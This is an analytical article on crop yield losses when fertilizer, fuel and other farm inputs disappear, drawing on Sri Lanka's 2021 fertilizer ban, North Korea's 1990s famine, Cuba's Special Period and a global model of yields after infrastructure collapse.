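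Imports did not solve the problem either. Sri Lanka ordered 99,000 tonnes of seaweed fertilizer from China, but rejected the first shipment after scientists found harmful bacteria in it. It also bought a liquid "nano" fertilizer from India that cost about $63,000 per tonne of nitrogen, 36 times as much as urea.

On July 31 the government replaced the ban with a licensing system, but PRCI reported soon afterward that the government had not issued any licenses for chemical fertilizer. After months of protests by farmers, the government lifted the ban on November 24. This was too late for the rice already in the ground, because fertilizer takes about six months to get from a foreign seller to a Sri Lankan field.

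### Rice harvests season by season

Sri Lanka has two rice crops a year. Farmers sow the main one, Maha, around October and harvest it in February and March. They sow the smaller one, Yala, in April and May and harvest it in August and September. In 2020 the two crops produced 5.12 million tonnes of paddy (rice still in its husk), with 3.20 million from Maha and 1.92 million from Yala.

The figures for the next six seasons come mostly from the *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission (CFSAM)* (2023), a joint report by FAO and the World Food Programme. Output for the last two seasons is based on official data in The Morning and Rice News Today, and yields for those seasons are calculated from output and area.

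| Season | Urea distributed (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Output (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maha 2020/21 | 175 | 4.3 | 3.06 |
| Yala 2021 | 188 | 4.3 | 2.09 |
| Maha 2021/22 | 0 | 2.85 | 1.93 |
| Yala 2022 | 57 | 3.4 | 1.46 |
| Maha 2022/23 | 120 | about 3.8 | about 2.6 |
| Yala 2023 | 78 (in stock in March) | about 4.3 | about 1.9 |

The ban began while farmers were planting the 2021 Yala crop, yet that harvest was excellent. Warehouses, shops and farms already held enough fertilizer to give the crop a full dose, and imports took about four months to stop completely. The first poor harvest therefore came about ten months after the ban began.

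The 2021/22 Maha rice yield was the lowest in nearly 50 years, even though farmers harvested a record area, according to the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. The 34% loss lies between the first-season losses of wheat near Beijing (13%) and in England (45%), where nitrogen left in the soil also fed the crop. Farmers lost about 18 kg of paddy for each kilogram of nitrogen withheld, though a lack of pesticides and other nutrients caused part of this loss.

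The zero in the table counts only official distribution. Some farmers probably used a little fertilizer that they had left over or bought on the black market, which also sold useless and hazardous products. Losses varied widely by district. The *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission (CFSAM)* (2022) reports that yields fell by 59% in Batticaloa, on the east coast, but by only 11% in Kurunegala, in the northwest. The worst losses were mostly in the dry zone, where farmers were poorer and grew fast-maturing varieties that need fertilizer at the right time. Floods and dry spells added to the damage in some of these districts.

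The official figures may also understate the national loss. Officials measure sampled grain by volume and convert it to weight at a fixed rate, but rice grown with too little fertilizer has more half-empty grains, which weigh less. From measurements in 2023, FAO and WFP concluded that this method could overstate yields by 10 to 15%. If the error was as large in the 2021/22 Maha season, the true yield was about 2.5 tonnes per hectare and the loss was slightly over 40%.

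Farmers reported even heavier losses. Daily Mirror's *Gota's shift to organic farming led to 50% drop in rice yield* reports that a survey by HARTI, a state farm research institute, compared the two Maha seasons and found that yields had fallen by more than half. Farmers answered from memory, and some may have exaggerated because the government had promised to compensate them for lost yield. The official estimate is better evidence because it comes from grain cut and measured on about 4,000 plots.

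### Maize and tea

Maize output fell further than rice output, from 475,000 tonnes in 2020/21 to 259,000 a year later. Yield dropped from 4.4 to 3.1 tonnes per hectare, and the harvested area shrank from 108,000 to 84,000 hectares. Many farmers did not plant because they expected weeds and insects to ruin an unsprayed crop. Most of the maize goes to animal feed, and the shortage helped put poultry farms out of business. In several districts, up to 80% of poultry farms closed.

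Tea output fell 16%, from about 299 million kg in 2021 to 251 million in 2022, and recovered only to 256 million in 2023. Drechsel and colleagues put the loss at 18% and attribute it to both the ban and the later removal of subsidies. They cite an estimate that the lost tea was worth $425 million, more than the country had been spending on fertilizer each year.

### How much of the loss did the ban cause?

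The best estimate of the ban's effect on rice comes from *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026), which combined customs records, official harvest data and satellite estimates of yield. It found that Maha rice yields fell by about 25% after accounting for weather. The raw fall was 34%, and weather may explain part of the difference. The choice of comparison year also affects the result, because yields varied before the ban.

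Firms that exported crops needing a lot of fertilizer were more exposed to the ban than firms that exported crops needing little. Both groups faced the same national crisis, so the difference in how their exports changed should mostly reflect the ban. Over the next four quarters, the more exposed firms' exports fell by 35% relative to the others'.

Sri Lanka's other troubles, the fall of the rupee and fuel shortages, can't explain much of the loss in the Maha harvest. The rupee lost more than 40% of its value between March and July 2022, and fuel shortages became severe from March, when most of the crop was already ripe or harvested. FAO and WFP also found that farmers had enough fuel and machinery to plant and harvest the crop.

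High world fertilizer prices are harder to rule out. Even without a ban, the government might have bought less fertilizer in 2021 because prices were rising everywhere. But it could probably still have bought most of what farmers needed. S&P Global (2022) put the expected bill for 2021–22 at $300 million to $400 million, and the country had an estimated $3.1 billion in reserves in December 2021, although fuel, medicine and debt payments competed for the same money.

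The 2022 Yala crop is much weaker evidence about the ban. The ban had ended five months before planting, and part of the crop's loss would have happened without it. By planting time, farmers were paying 40,000 to 50,000 rupees for a 50 kg bag of urea that had cost them 1,500 before the ban. Several told FAO and WFP that they could afford only 10 to 20% of the nitrogen their crops needed. The government also lacked the foreign currency to import more, and some fields went unirrigated because there was no fuel for the pumps.

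The government banned fertilizer and pesticides together, so these estimates include the effects of both bans, which nobody has measured separately. Weeds infested many rice fields in both seasons. In a survey cited by Drechsel and colleagues, 73 to 81% of farmers, depending on the sector, reported more insects, disease or weeds. The lack of fertilizer was probably the larger problem for rice, because farmers had coped with earlier bans on particular pesticides.

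Ghose and colleagues also built an economic model of the country's 25 districts. In the model, the ban lowered average welfare by the equivalent of a 7.3% cut in income. The loss was about 19.5% for farmers but only 0.7% for workers who could move to other jobs. Rural wages fell and crop prices rose, which gave farmers a reason to put more effort into their fields. This offset 39% of the modeled rice loss, reducing it to 25% from the 41% it would have been if wages and prices had stayed the same.

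They argue that, for this reason, small field trials exaggerate the damage from a national shortage. That may be true of many trials, but extra labor cannot replace nitrogen in the soil, and they inferred the offset from their model rather than observing it. In their model, cutting Sri Lanka's fertilizer supply by 36%, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz might, lowers rice yields by only 4.7%. Losing nearly all of it cut yields by about five times as much.

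### Was the mistake the ban or its speed?

Supporters of organic farming mostly blamed the speed of the change. In July 2021, Verité Research, a Colombo think tank, surveyed farmers and found broad support for a move to organic fertilizer, but they wanted more time and lacked the know-how. The ban gave them about two weeks instead of the ten years in the plan. Farmers had no reliable supply of compost, and there were few standards to keep bad products off the market.

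*Chronic Kidney Disease of Unknown Aetiology (CKDu)* (2023) rejects the explanation that Sri Lanka merely tried to go "too fast, too soon", because replacing a few bags of mineral fertilizer takes tonnes of organic material. Economists had also criticized the ban itself at the time. In May 2021, IFPRI's *The ban overkill* warned that import bans reduce supply and raise prices at home.

Drechsel and colleagues tested whether a slower change could have worked. They added up the nitrogen in the country's compost, manure, rice straw and sewage sludge, and compared it with the roughly 65,500 tonnes that rice farmers normally got from urea. Their cost figures imply these results:

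| Scenario | Shortfall in nitrogen for rice (tonnes a year) | Share of urea replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Use everything available in 2021 | about 54,000 | 17% |
| Invest in collection and composting until 2025 | about 32,000 | 51% |

A few more years would therefore have tripled the supply, but rice would still have been short of half its usual nitrogen, with nothing left for tea or rubber. The calculation favors compost by treating its slow-release nitrogen as equal to urea's, but it omits nitrogen fixed by legumes and by microbes in the paddies, which might have narrowed the gap. Filling the remaining gap with imported seaweed fertilizer would have cost $159 million a year, compared with $114 million for all of the urea.

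Critics of the policy have the stronger case, at least against a complete ban. A gradual change would have avoided much of the damage in 2022, and farmers could probably have used less urea without losing much rice. But Sri Lanka did not have enough organic nitrogen to replace all its synthetic nitrogen on any schedule the government considered. Its agriculture department now recommends a mixture of 70% chemical and 30% organic fertilizer.

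The ban did not save foreign currency either. The government spent more on imported rice and animal feed than the $400 million that fertilizer usually cost. In Ghose and colleagues' model, farm exports also fell by $596 million.

### Why hunger did not become famine

The poor harvests coincided with a wider economic collapse in 2022. Tax cuts in 2019, the loss of tourism and heavy debts had drained the treasury, and Sri Lanka defaulted in May. Mass protests over prices and shortages drove Prime Minister Mahinda Rajapaksa from office that month, and his brother, the president, fled the country and resigned in July. The ban added to public anger, but the debt crisis had begun before it.

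The price of rice rose from 112 rupees a kilogram in June 2021 to 246 in July 2022. In mid-2022, FAO and WFP estimated that 6.2 million people, or 28% of the population, were moderately short of food and another 66,000 were severely short. Nearly half of households were eating smaller portions, and one in four were eating fewer meals.

Sri Lanka still had enough rice. Its people eat about 2.54 million tonnes of milled rice a year. The 2022 harvest provided about 2.04 million tonnes, and traders and the government imported a record 783,000 tonnes, mostly from India, bringing the total to 2.82 million. Before the ban, a normal harvest was about a third larger than the country needed. Hunger spread mainly because families could not afford food, and wheat imports fell by 30% at the same time.

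India lent Sri Lanka money for essential imports, and donors sent food, including 45,000 tonnes of rice in the first half of 2022. The government made emergency cash payments to poor families, partly with World Bank funds. By March 2023 the number of people moderately short of food had fallen to 3.9 million, although more households than before were selling belongings, borrowing or taking similar steps to get by. All this help came from countries whose farms still had fertilizer. Sri Lanka's rice imports were about 1.5% of the world rice trade, so the extra demand hardly affected other countries.

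### How quickly harvests recovered

The recovery began with 65,500 tonnes of urea bought on Indian credit for the 2022 Yala season. Before it arrived, farmers had started work on only 248,000 hectares, according to a government report in Daily Mirror (2023). The planted area then rose to 512,000 hectares. The government had an interest in praising its own program, but FAO and WFP also found that news of the urea had prompted late planting. The government's threat to take over idle rice land may also have contributed. FAO and WFP had forecast a harvest of 1.12 million tonnes, and the official result was 1.46 million.

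For the next Maha crop, the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the United States and India helped supply fertilizer. Farmers received 120 kg of urea per hectare, about two-thirds of the earlier amount, with almost no potassium and no phosphorus. Yields still returned to nearly 90% of their pre-ban level. Like the plots near Beijing that received nitrogen again after 14 years, the rice fields responded in the first season.

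FAO and WFP blamed the remaining loss mainly on the lack of phosphorus and potassium, and saw yellowing rice in every district. That may be right for some fields, but farmers were also short of urea, and in trials elsewhere a lack of phosphorus or potassium took years to clearly reduce yields. Many farmers also resowed old seed because they could not afford new seed.

Total output was 4.51 million tonnes in 2023, compared with 5.15 million in 2021. The recovery then seems to have stalled. Officials expected the 2023/24 Maha crop to yield 2.61 million tonnes, about the same as the year before, according to EconomyNext's *Sri Lanka expects rice harvest of 2.61mn tonnes in main season*.

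## Why did North Korea's farming collapse in the 1990s?

North Korea's farming collapsed mainly because the country lost cheap Soviet oil and other imports. Its farmers lost most of their fertilizer and diesel, and part of their irrigation water, for years, whereas Sri Lanka's farmers lost most of their fertilizer for one main season. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that North Korea's grain harvest fell by a third between 1990 and 1994, before the floods that the government later blamed. The famine that followed probably killed between a quarter of a million and a million people, and the government's decisions about rations, imports and aid made it much worse. Cuba lost the same Soviet supplies and went hungry, but had no comparable famine.

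### Farming around 1990

Most of North Korea is mountainous, so farmers can cultivate only about 2 million hectares, of which 1.4 million suit cereals. Frost limits most fields to one main crop a year. From the 1960s the government tried to feed a largely urban population from this land by using machinery, electricity, irrigation and chemicals. According to Noland and Haggard's *Famine in North Korea* (2007), this created one of the world's most input-intensive farming systems.

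*Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000) describes how North Korea's farming worked. Farmers needed about 700,000 tonnes of fertilizer nutrients (nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium) a year, and the country made 80 to 90% of its own fertilizer. They had about 70,000 diesel tractors, or seven for every 100 hectares of the main rice and maize land. More than 30,000 pumping stations, most of them electric, watered nearly a million hectares. In one large irrigation district, the pumps lifted water an average of 50 meters, much too high to do by hand.

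North Korea has coal and rivers for hydropower, but it produces no oil or natural gas. In 1990 it imported about 2.5 million tonnes of crude oil and 0.6 million tonnes of refined fuel, with heavy Soviet subsidies. Even before the subsidies ended, it had fallen behind on payments to its three main oil suppliers, according to the CIA's *North Korea*.

### How the oil shortage spread

In 1990 the Soviet Union began to demand world prices, paid in foreign currency. By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to 10% of their 1987–90 average. China made up part of the loss and by then supplied 77% of North Korea's imported fuel and 68% of its imported food. But that year China also began to ask for cash, and it cut back its maize exports. By 1996 North Korea's oil imports had fallen to about 40% of their 1990 level.

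Coal and electricity output fell by about half over the same period, although both came from domestic sources. Much of the equipment was Soviet-built and worn out, and cheap spare parts no longer arrived. The shortages then made one another worse. Many of the trains that carried coal to factories and power stations ran on electricity, so they delivered less coal as power failed. With less coal, factories made less steel and fewer spare parts, so more trains broke down and crews could not repair the tracks. Floods in 1995 and 1996 filled coal mines with water and hydropower reservoirs with silt.

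Fertilizer supply depended on coal, electricity and railways. Making 700,000 tonnes of nutrients took up to 2 million tonnes of coal and 5 billion kWh of electricity, about a fifth of the country's electricity output in 1996. Trains then had to carry as much as 2.5 million tonnes of finished fertilizer to farms. Williams and colleagues identify coal as the industry's raw material, but it was mainly petroleum according to FAO/WFP (1998), the report of a joint crop assessment mission. Different plants may have used different materials, but both were scarce. The important nitrogen plant at Hamhung, on the east coast, had stopped working by 1994.

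More than half of all irrigation pumping took place in May, when farmers flooded the paddies for transplanting. This required at least 900 megawatts, over a third of what the grid could deliver in 1996. UN experts who examined the records of three major pumping stations found an average of nearly 600 power failures a year, totaling more than 2,300 hours. They estimated that crops received about a quarter less water than they needed.

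Farms lost an even larger share of their diesel. National supply fell from 750,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 300,000, but the army cut its use only from 200,000 to 160,000. The remaining 140,000 tonnes would have been enough for farms alone, but factories, trucks and fishing boats needed it too. Farms got 25,000 to 35,000 tonnes a year, down from at least 120,000 in 1990.

By 1998 farmers were growing the entire maize crop with hand labor and draft animals, and using tractors on rice only for the first plowing. Williams and colleagues estimate that field work took 743 million hours a year instead of the normal 450 million. Some of the tractors that still ran had to haul goods because trucks had broken down. The 1998 FAO/WFP mission saw harvested rice left in piles in the fields for three weeks or more, losing grain, because there were no trucks to collect it.

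### Year-by-year figures

The government published few reliable statistics, so most annual figures are uncertain. The energy studies give oil amounts only for selected years. Von Hippel, Savage and Hayes (2002) estimate that crude imports in 2000 were about 600,000 tonnes or less, roughly a quarter of the 1990 level. The closest thing to an annual series is the IEA's estimate of net imports of all energy, including coal, as a percentage of energy use, reproduced in IndexMundi's *Dem. People's Rep. Korea*. Total energy use was also falling, so imports fell faster than these percentages.

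| Year | Net energy imports (% of energy use) | Fertilizer nutrients (thousand tonnes) | Grain, government figure (million tonnes) | Grain, outside estimate (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 13.0 | 600–800 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| 1991 | 11.4 | disputed | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 1992 | 11.8 | disputed | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| 1993 | 11.7 | disputed | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 1994 | 8.7 | disputed | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 1995 | 8.9 | 140–210 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
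| 1996 | 7.5 | 140–210 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1997 | 5.6 | about 140 (nitrogen only) | – | 2.7 |
| 1998 | 7.8 | 116 | – | 3.5 |

The outside grain estimates come from the US Department of Agriculture up to 1996 and from FAO/WFP after that. The fertilizer figure for 1990 is domestic production, and those for 1995 and 1996 are based on Williams and colleagues' estimate that farmers received 20 to 30% of their normal supply. For the years in between, one set of figures shows fertilizer use falling steadily, while another shows little decline before a sudden drop in 1994.

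North Korea had 70,000 to 75,000 tractors. There is no annual count of how many worked, but in 1998 FAO/WFP estimated that about 20% of motorized farm capacity was still usable, the equivalent of perhaps 15,000 tractors.

One grain series shows harvests staying near 9 million tonnes until 1993 and collapsing in 1995, which suggests the floods were the main cause. The other shows harvests shrinking from 1990, so something else must have started the decline. Noland and Haggard find the steady decline much more plausible. The government launched a campaign to eat only two meals a day in 1991, which would make little sense after a bumper harvest. Its early figures may also have included the weight of rice husks. The government had a motive to hide weakness before 1995 and to exaggerate its losses once it was asking for aid.

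### How much of the loss came from each input?

The lack of fertilizer probably caused most of the fall in yields. FAO/WFP (1997) estimated that rice and maize received 50 to 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare that year, compared with an optimum of 120 to 125 kg. Yields were still fairly high for so little fertilizer, which FAO/WFP attributed to nutrients left in the soil from earlier years, extra hand labor, and good soils that could yield about 3 tonnes per hectare with no fertilizer.

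In the Nautilus Institute's *Second Thematic Roundtable on Agricultural Recovery & Environmental Protection* (2000), UN advisers calculated that the fertilizer farmers applied in 1998 should have yielded 3.6 tonnes of rice per hectare, compared with 6 tonnes at full fertilizer rates. The government reported an actual yield of 2.7 tonnes, but FAO/WFP's harvest and area figures work out to 3.6. The lack of fertilizer therefore explains about 70% of the shortfall from 6 tonnes by the government's figure and all of it by FAO/WFP's. However, the 6 tonnes is a target for good conditions, and average yields in 1990 may have been lower.

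Farms that received fertilizer from an aid project in 1998 had rice yields well above the national average. This fits the same explanation, but the project chose some of the best land, so its results overstate the effect of fertilizer.

Irrigation mattered most in dry years. In 1997, during the worst drought in decades, FAO/WFP estimated that maize yielded 3.5 tonnes per hectare with continuous irrigation, 1.75 with partial irrigation and 0.7 on rain alone. Half of the maize land had no irrigation, and the total maize harvest was about half of what FAO/WFP would have expected in good weather. Rice lost much less. Although the pumping system was damaged, more than three-quarters of the rice was on land that received water throughout the season, which saved most of the crop. Williams and colleagues warned that a long grid failure during the irrigation season could destroy nearly all of the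 rice.

The effect of the missing machinery is harder to measure. Transplanting by hand takes longer, and a late crop may not ripen before the frost. Farmers introduced faster-maturing varieties to fit in a second crop of barley, wheat or potatoes despite having too few working machines. These varieties may have yielded up to a tonne less per hectare, but the second crop more than made up for the loss.

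Some of the damage came from how people coped. Families without coal burned crop residues that would otherwise have fed animals or returned nutrients to the soil. They also cut more wood, and farmers cleared steep hillsides to plant maize. Both increased erosion, which filled rivers and reservoirs with silt, worsened flooding and reduced hydropower. Oxen replaced some tractors but were often underfed, and people doing heavier work needed more food just as rations shrank.

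Harvests improved when inputs returned. In 1999 farmers applied 38% more fertilizer to rice than the year before, and the government reported a yield of 4.0 tonnes, though nearly ideal weather for rice also helped. FAO/WFP's *Crop and Food Supply Assessment Mission to the DPRK* (2003) attributed a continuing recovery to good weather, donated fertilizer, more electricity for pumps, and more fuel and spare parts.

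### Floods, collective farms or government decisions?

The government blamed natural disasters, saying that the 1995 floods had destroyed 1.9 million tonnes of grain and displaced 5.4 million people. The floods were severe, and a study of satellite images suggested that they affected as much as 42% of the country's rice paddies. But the US Department of Agriculture's estimate for 1995 is higher than for 1994, and FAO/WFP put the losses from the 1996 floods at only about 300,000 tonnes. Noland and Haggard also cite a statistical analysis by the economists Heather Smith and Yiping Huang, who concluded that the loss of farm inputs triggered the crisis and that weather was at most a secondary cause.

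Collective farming cannot explain why harvests began to fall when they did, because harvests had grown under the same system in the 1970s and 1980s. But it did make the shortage harder to manage. Cooperatives had to sell their grain to the state at low prices in return for fertilizer, fuel and consumer goods that the state could no longer supply. After the 1995 harvest, the government cut farmers' grain rations from 167 to 107 kg a year. Many farmers apparently responded by hiding grain or harvesting it early. In 1996 about half of the maize crop, more than a million tonnes, disappeared before the official harvest. FAO/WFP thought hungry people had eaten it, while Noland and Haggard suspect that farmers also hoarded some.

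The public distribution system, which supplied rations to 60 to 70% of the population, was breaking down before the floods. Official rations for most city dwellers had been 600 to 700 g of grain a day. The government cut them by 10% after 1987 and by another 10% in 1992. In a survey of refugees in China, 64% of those who gave a date said regular distribution had stopped by the end of 1994. Most respondents came from the hard-hit northeast, so the system may have lasted longer elsewhere.

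How much food people got depended heavily on where they lived. The northeast had many industrial cities and poor farmland, and the railways could no longer move much grain there. The government also seems to have sent the region less food. Until mid-1997 the government insisted that food aid arrive through a west coast port, although transport across the country had broken down. In November 1997, people who relied on rations received an average of 9.9 kg of grain in Pyongyang, the capital, but 5.6 kg in Kangwon, on the east coast. From April to August 1998 they received nothing in any province.

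Noland and Haggard argue that the country could have avoided famine despite its poor harvests. Grain imports fell from 1.09 million tonnes in 1993 to 0.49 million in 1994. FAO/WFP estimated that a person needs at least 167 kg of grain a year, so the lost imports would have fed 3.6 million people for a year. The government did not openly appeal for aid until August 1995, and when aid arrived, the government cut its own food purchases. In 1999 it bought 40 fighter jets while importing less than 200,000 tonnes of grain commercially.

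A rough food balance for the worst period narrowly supports their argument. The lowest estimate of the 1996 harvest is 2.5 million tonnes, and imports and aid in 1997 added 1.63 million, for a total of 4.13 million. The population of 22.2 million needed at least about 3.7 million tonnes, and seed took roughly another 0.1 million. That left about 0.3 million tonnes, which would have been used up if spoilage and animal feed took 8% of the supply. Noland and Haggard think minimum grain needs were about 20% lower, because people also ate potatoes and beans. This would leave a larger margin, but only if officials could collect the grain and move it to the people who needed it.

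The government had little foreign currency, and other countries were slow to respond. At talks in Geneva in 1994, North Korea asked the United States for 2.5 million tonnes of food aid, but the American negotiators apparently did not realize how large a shortage this implied. Vietnam also lost Soviet support, but it nearly tripled its exports between 1990 and 1995 by opening its economy. North Korea's exports fell by more than half over the same period. The loss of inputs probably caused most of the fall in harvests, and the government's choices probably determined whether the shortage became a famine.

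### How many people died?

Estimates of the death toll range from about 200,000 to 3 million or more, as Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, pointed out. They reached a figure of 600,000 to 1 million themselves. A later estimate by South Korea's statistics agency comes from Kim, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*. The main figures differ in both method and period:

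| Source | Excess deaths | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean officials | 220,000 | 1995–1998 | Official statements |
| Kim | 482,000 | 1994–2005 | Censuses of 1993 and 2008 |
| Goodkind and West | 600,000–1 million | 1996–2000 | Child nutrition survey and death patterns from China's famine of 1958–1961 |
| Hwang Jang-yop, a senior defector | 3 million | 1995–1997 | Internal party reports |

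The highest estimates of deaths have the weakest support. One estimate of 3 million relied on the number of delegates in the national assembly, assuming that each represented 30,000 people. Kim rejects it because in 1992 the government had changed how it set the number of delegates. Refugee surveys also exaggerate the national toll. In one survey, 29% of the refugees' family members had died, which would mean more than 6 million deaths if the same share had died nationwide. But the refugees came mostly from the northeast, and families that had lost members were probably more likely to flee.

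Census estimates cover the whole country, but they depend on the government's honesty. The 1993 census also left about 690,000 people, probably including many soldiers, out of its age tables. This made some groups of young men appear to grow between the 1993 and 2008 censuses, which Kim had to correct for. Other demographers estimated 240,000 to 420,000 deaths from the same two censuses. A toll in the hundreds of thousands seems most likely. A toll of 3 million would be about 14% of the population, which is hard to reconcile with the 2008 census.

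Many people died of disease rather than starvation. In a 1998 survey, refugees attributed 51% of deaths to disease alone and 33% to starvation alone. The energy shortage contributed directly to the deaths from disease, because hospitals had no heat or power and many families had no fuel to boil drinking water.

Food aid probably prevented a higher death toll. The World Food Programme eventually fed more than a third of the population, according to *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*.

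### Why Cuba had no comparable famine

Cuba also lost its Soviet oil, fertilizer, pesticides and spare parts after 1990. During what the government called the "Special Period", farm output fell by 54% between 1989 and 1994, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. Average food intake fell from 2,908 kilocalories a day in the 1980s to 1,863 in 1993. doc.surf's *Special Period* also gives a smaller fall, from 3,052 to 2,099. Both estimates amount to a loss of about a third. Many people lost weight, and an outbreak of nerve disease linked to poor diet affected about 50,000.

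Cubans could lose more of their food than North Koreans could before they starved. North Korea's standard urban ration provided about 2,100 to 2,450 kilocalories even before the cuts, and most city families could afford little else. Cuba had also used much of its land for export crops. Two of these, sugar and tobacco, suffered some of the worst losses, so part of the 54% decline was not food that Cubans would have eaten. Farmers could plant food on some of that land, and the tropical climate let them do so all year. North Korean farmers who missed the spring planting had to wait until the next spring.

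Cuba's government also changed course sooner. It kept its ration system running and broke up many state farms into smaller units, a shift that Food First's *Cuba's New Agricultural Revolution* (2000) describes. In 1993 it legalized the use of dollars, which brought in money from relatives abroad, and in 1994 it allowed farmers to sell surplus food at market prices. North Korea let families tend slightly larger gardens and tolerated some markets, but it also tried to take back grain it had already given to farmers. A comparison of only two countries cannot show how much each difference mattered.

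Admirers of Cuba's low-input farming sometimes overstate its recovery. *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (Monthly Review, 2012) reports that food production per person grew by 4.2% a year from 1996 through 2005, the best performance in Latin America and the Caribbean. Ten years of growth at that rate raises production by about half. If production had first fallen by half, that growth would bring it back to only three-quarters of its level before the crisis.

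## What do models predict if every input fails worldwide?

The most detailed model of a worldwide loss of farm inputs predicts that yields would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48% after that. It probably underestimates the later losses, because nitrogen affects yields much less in the model than in field experiments, and because the model assumes that farmers would still plant and harvest every field.

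Moersdorf and colleagues built the model for a scenario they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which electricity and the industry that depends on it fail worldwide for a year or more. They list a severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack and an extremely deadly pandemic as possible causes. Several of the researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

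### How the model works

The model compares places that use many inputs with places that use few. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world into grid cells about 9 km across at the equator. For each crop (wheat, maize, rice and soybean), they combined a map of yields around 2010 with maps of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They dropped cells with less than 100 hectares of the crop, which removed 44 to 72% of the cells but at most 3.2% of production. No global map of farm machinery exists, so they used a map of tillage methods to infer where farmers had tractors.

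They then fitted this equation separately for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

This is a gamma regression with a log link. The gamma distribution suits yields because they cannot be negative and a few cells yield far more than the rest. With the log link, each input multiplies the yield by some factor instead of adding a fixed number of tonnes.

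An earlier version shows how the factors combine. It comes from Mörsdorf (2021), in *Simulating potential yield if industry is disabled*, a master's thesis by the lead author of the later study. Applying its wheat coefficients to a rain-fed, mechanized cell with average input rates gives:

| Change after all stocks run out | Yield multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen falls from 88 to 8 kg per hectare | 0.79 |
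| Pesticides fall from 0.5 kg per hectare to zero | 0.82 |
| Tractors stop | 0.76 |
| Phosphorus falls from 12 kg per hectare to zero | 1.18 |
| All four together | 0.58 |

The cell loses 42% of its yield, close to the thesis's figure of 43% for wheat worldwide. But the regression also predicts that removing phosphorus would raise yields by 18%, which makes no sense for a nutrient. Farmers usually apply nitrogen and phosphorus together, so the regression could not separate their effects. For maize, it also gave nitrogen a slightly negative effect. Moersdorf and colleagues fixed this in the published version by dropping phosphorus and using nitrogen to represent both.

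They fitted the model to 80% of the cells and tested it on the other 20%. The model scored 0.47 for maize, 0.40 for rice, 0.36 for wheat and 0.32 for soybean on a scale devised by the economist Daniel McFadden, where zero means no better than guessing the average. McFadden described 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit for models of people's choices, so his benchmark is only a loose guide for crops.

The test was also fairly easy, because the test cells lie among the cells used for fitting and a single value on the nitrogen map can cover 36 cells. A good score shows that the model can reproduce today's yields, but it is weak evidence of what happens to a field that suddenly loses its inputs.

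### Phase 1 and phase 2

Moersdorf and colleagues divide the aftermath into two phases. In phase 1, the first year, people ration what is in storage. Phase 2 begins in the second year, when the stocks are gone.

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nitrogen | 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Farm machinery | Normal | None, replaced by cattle |
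| Irrigation | None that needs electric or diesel pumps | Same |
| Manure | Only from working cattle | Same |

The 12% comes from a 2017 FAO forecast that nitrogen supply in 2020 would exceed demand by 14.5 million tonnes. Crops were expected to receive 118.8 million tonnes that year. The figure is therefore one year's predicted surplus, not a count of the fertilizer in warehouses. The real stock would depend heavily on when industry stopped. Much of the season's fertilizer might already be on farms or at local dealers just before spring planting, but there could be very little left just afterward. The model also gives every farm the same 12% of its usual rate, although the fertilizer would produce more grain if the most heavily fertilized farms gave up a larger share.

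The model treats diesel inconsistently. In phase 1, tractors run normally because it assumes stored fuel lasts a year, but diesel irrigation pumps stop at once. Some farmers would surely use part of that fuel to save a drying crop, so the predicted phase 1 losses may be a little too high in places that rely on diesel pumps.

Mörsdorf and colleagues assume too much manure nitrogen. They expect people to slaughter most livestock for food and keep only working cattle, one for every 5 hectares. Each animal excretes about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, so they calculate that every hectare receives 8 kg, assuming that farmers collect all the manure and lose none of its nitrogen on the way to the crop. But in their data, the average wheat or maize grid cell gets only 5 to 7 kg of manure nitrogen per hectare today, when there are far more animals.

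### Predicted losses by crop and region

The published model gives these average losses of yield, compared with yields around 2010:

| Crop | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

Applying these percentages to the 2010 harvests in Mörsdorf's data gives a 31% drop in the combined production of the four crops in phase 1 and a 44% drop in phase 2, assuming farmers harvest the same area.

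Predicted losses differ by crop because each crop depends on different inputs. Soybean fixes its own nitrogen and is still farmed with tractors in phase 1, so most of its loss comes when the fuel runs out. Rice depends heavily on irrigation in the model, so most of its loss comes as soon as the pumps stop. For maize, going from full irrigation to none lowers the predicted yield by 40%, more than any other change in inputs. For wheat, nitrogen matters most, and the predicted yield differs by 45% between the highest and lowest nitrogen rates on the map. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the effect of nitrogen on rice, so neither is safe to use.

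The heaviest losses are in the regions that use the most inputs. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in phase 1 and 48% in phase 2, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. Averaged over the two phases, Asia loses 32% and Africa about 26%, with little change between phases. Within India, China and Indonesia, severe and mild losses occur close together because large industrial farms are near small low-input farms.

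The figure for Africa may be too low. The model overestimates very low yields. For every crop, the 2021 version's lowest prediction was at least eight times the lowest yield in the data. The model therefore predicts that many low-yielding fields would produce more after the catastrophe than they do now. Moersdorf and colleagues sensibly reject these gains as unrealistic, but they replace them with zero, which treats the fields as unharmed. They also had to leave out many African cells because the pesticide and machinery maps did not cover them. Many African farmers have little fertilizer to lose, but those who use it might lose much more than 26% of their yield, and even a 26% loss could be harder for poor families to survive.

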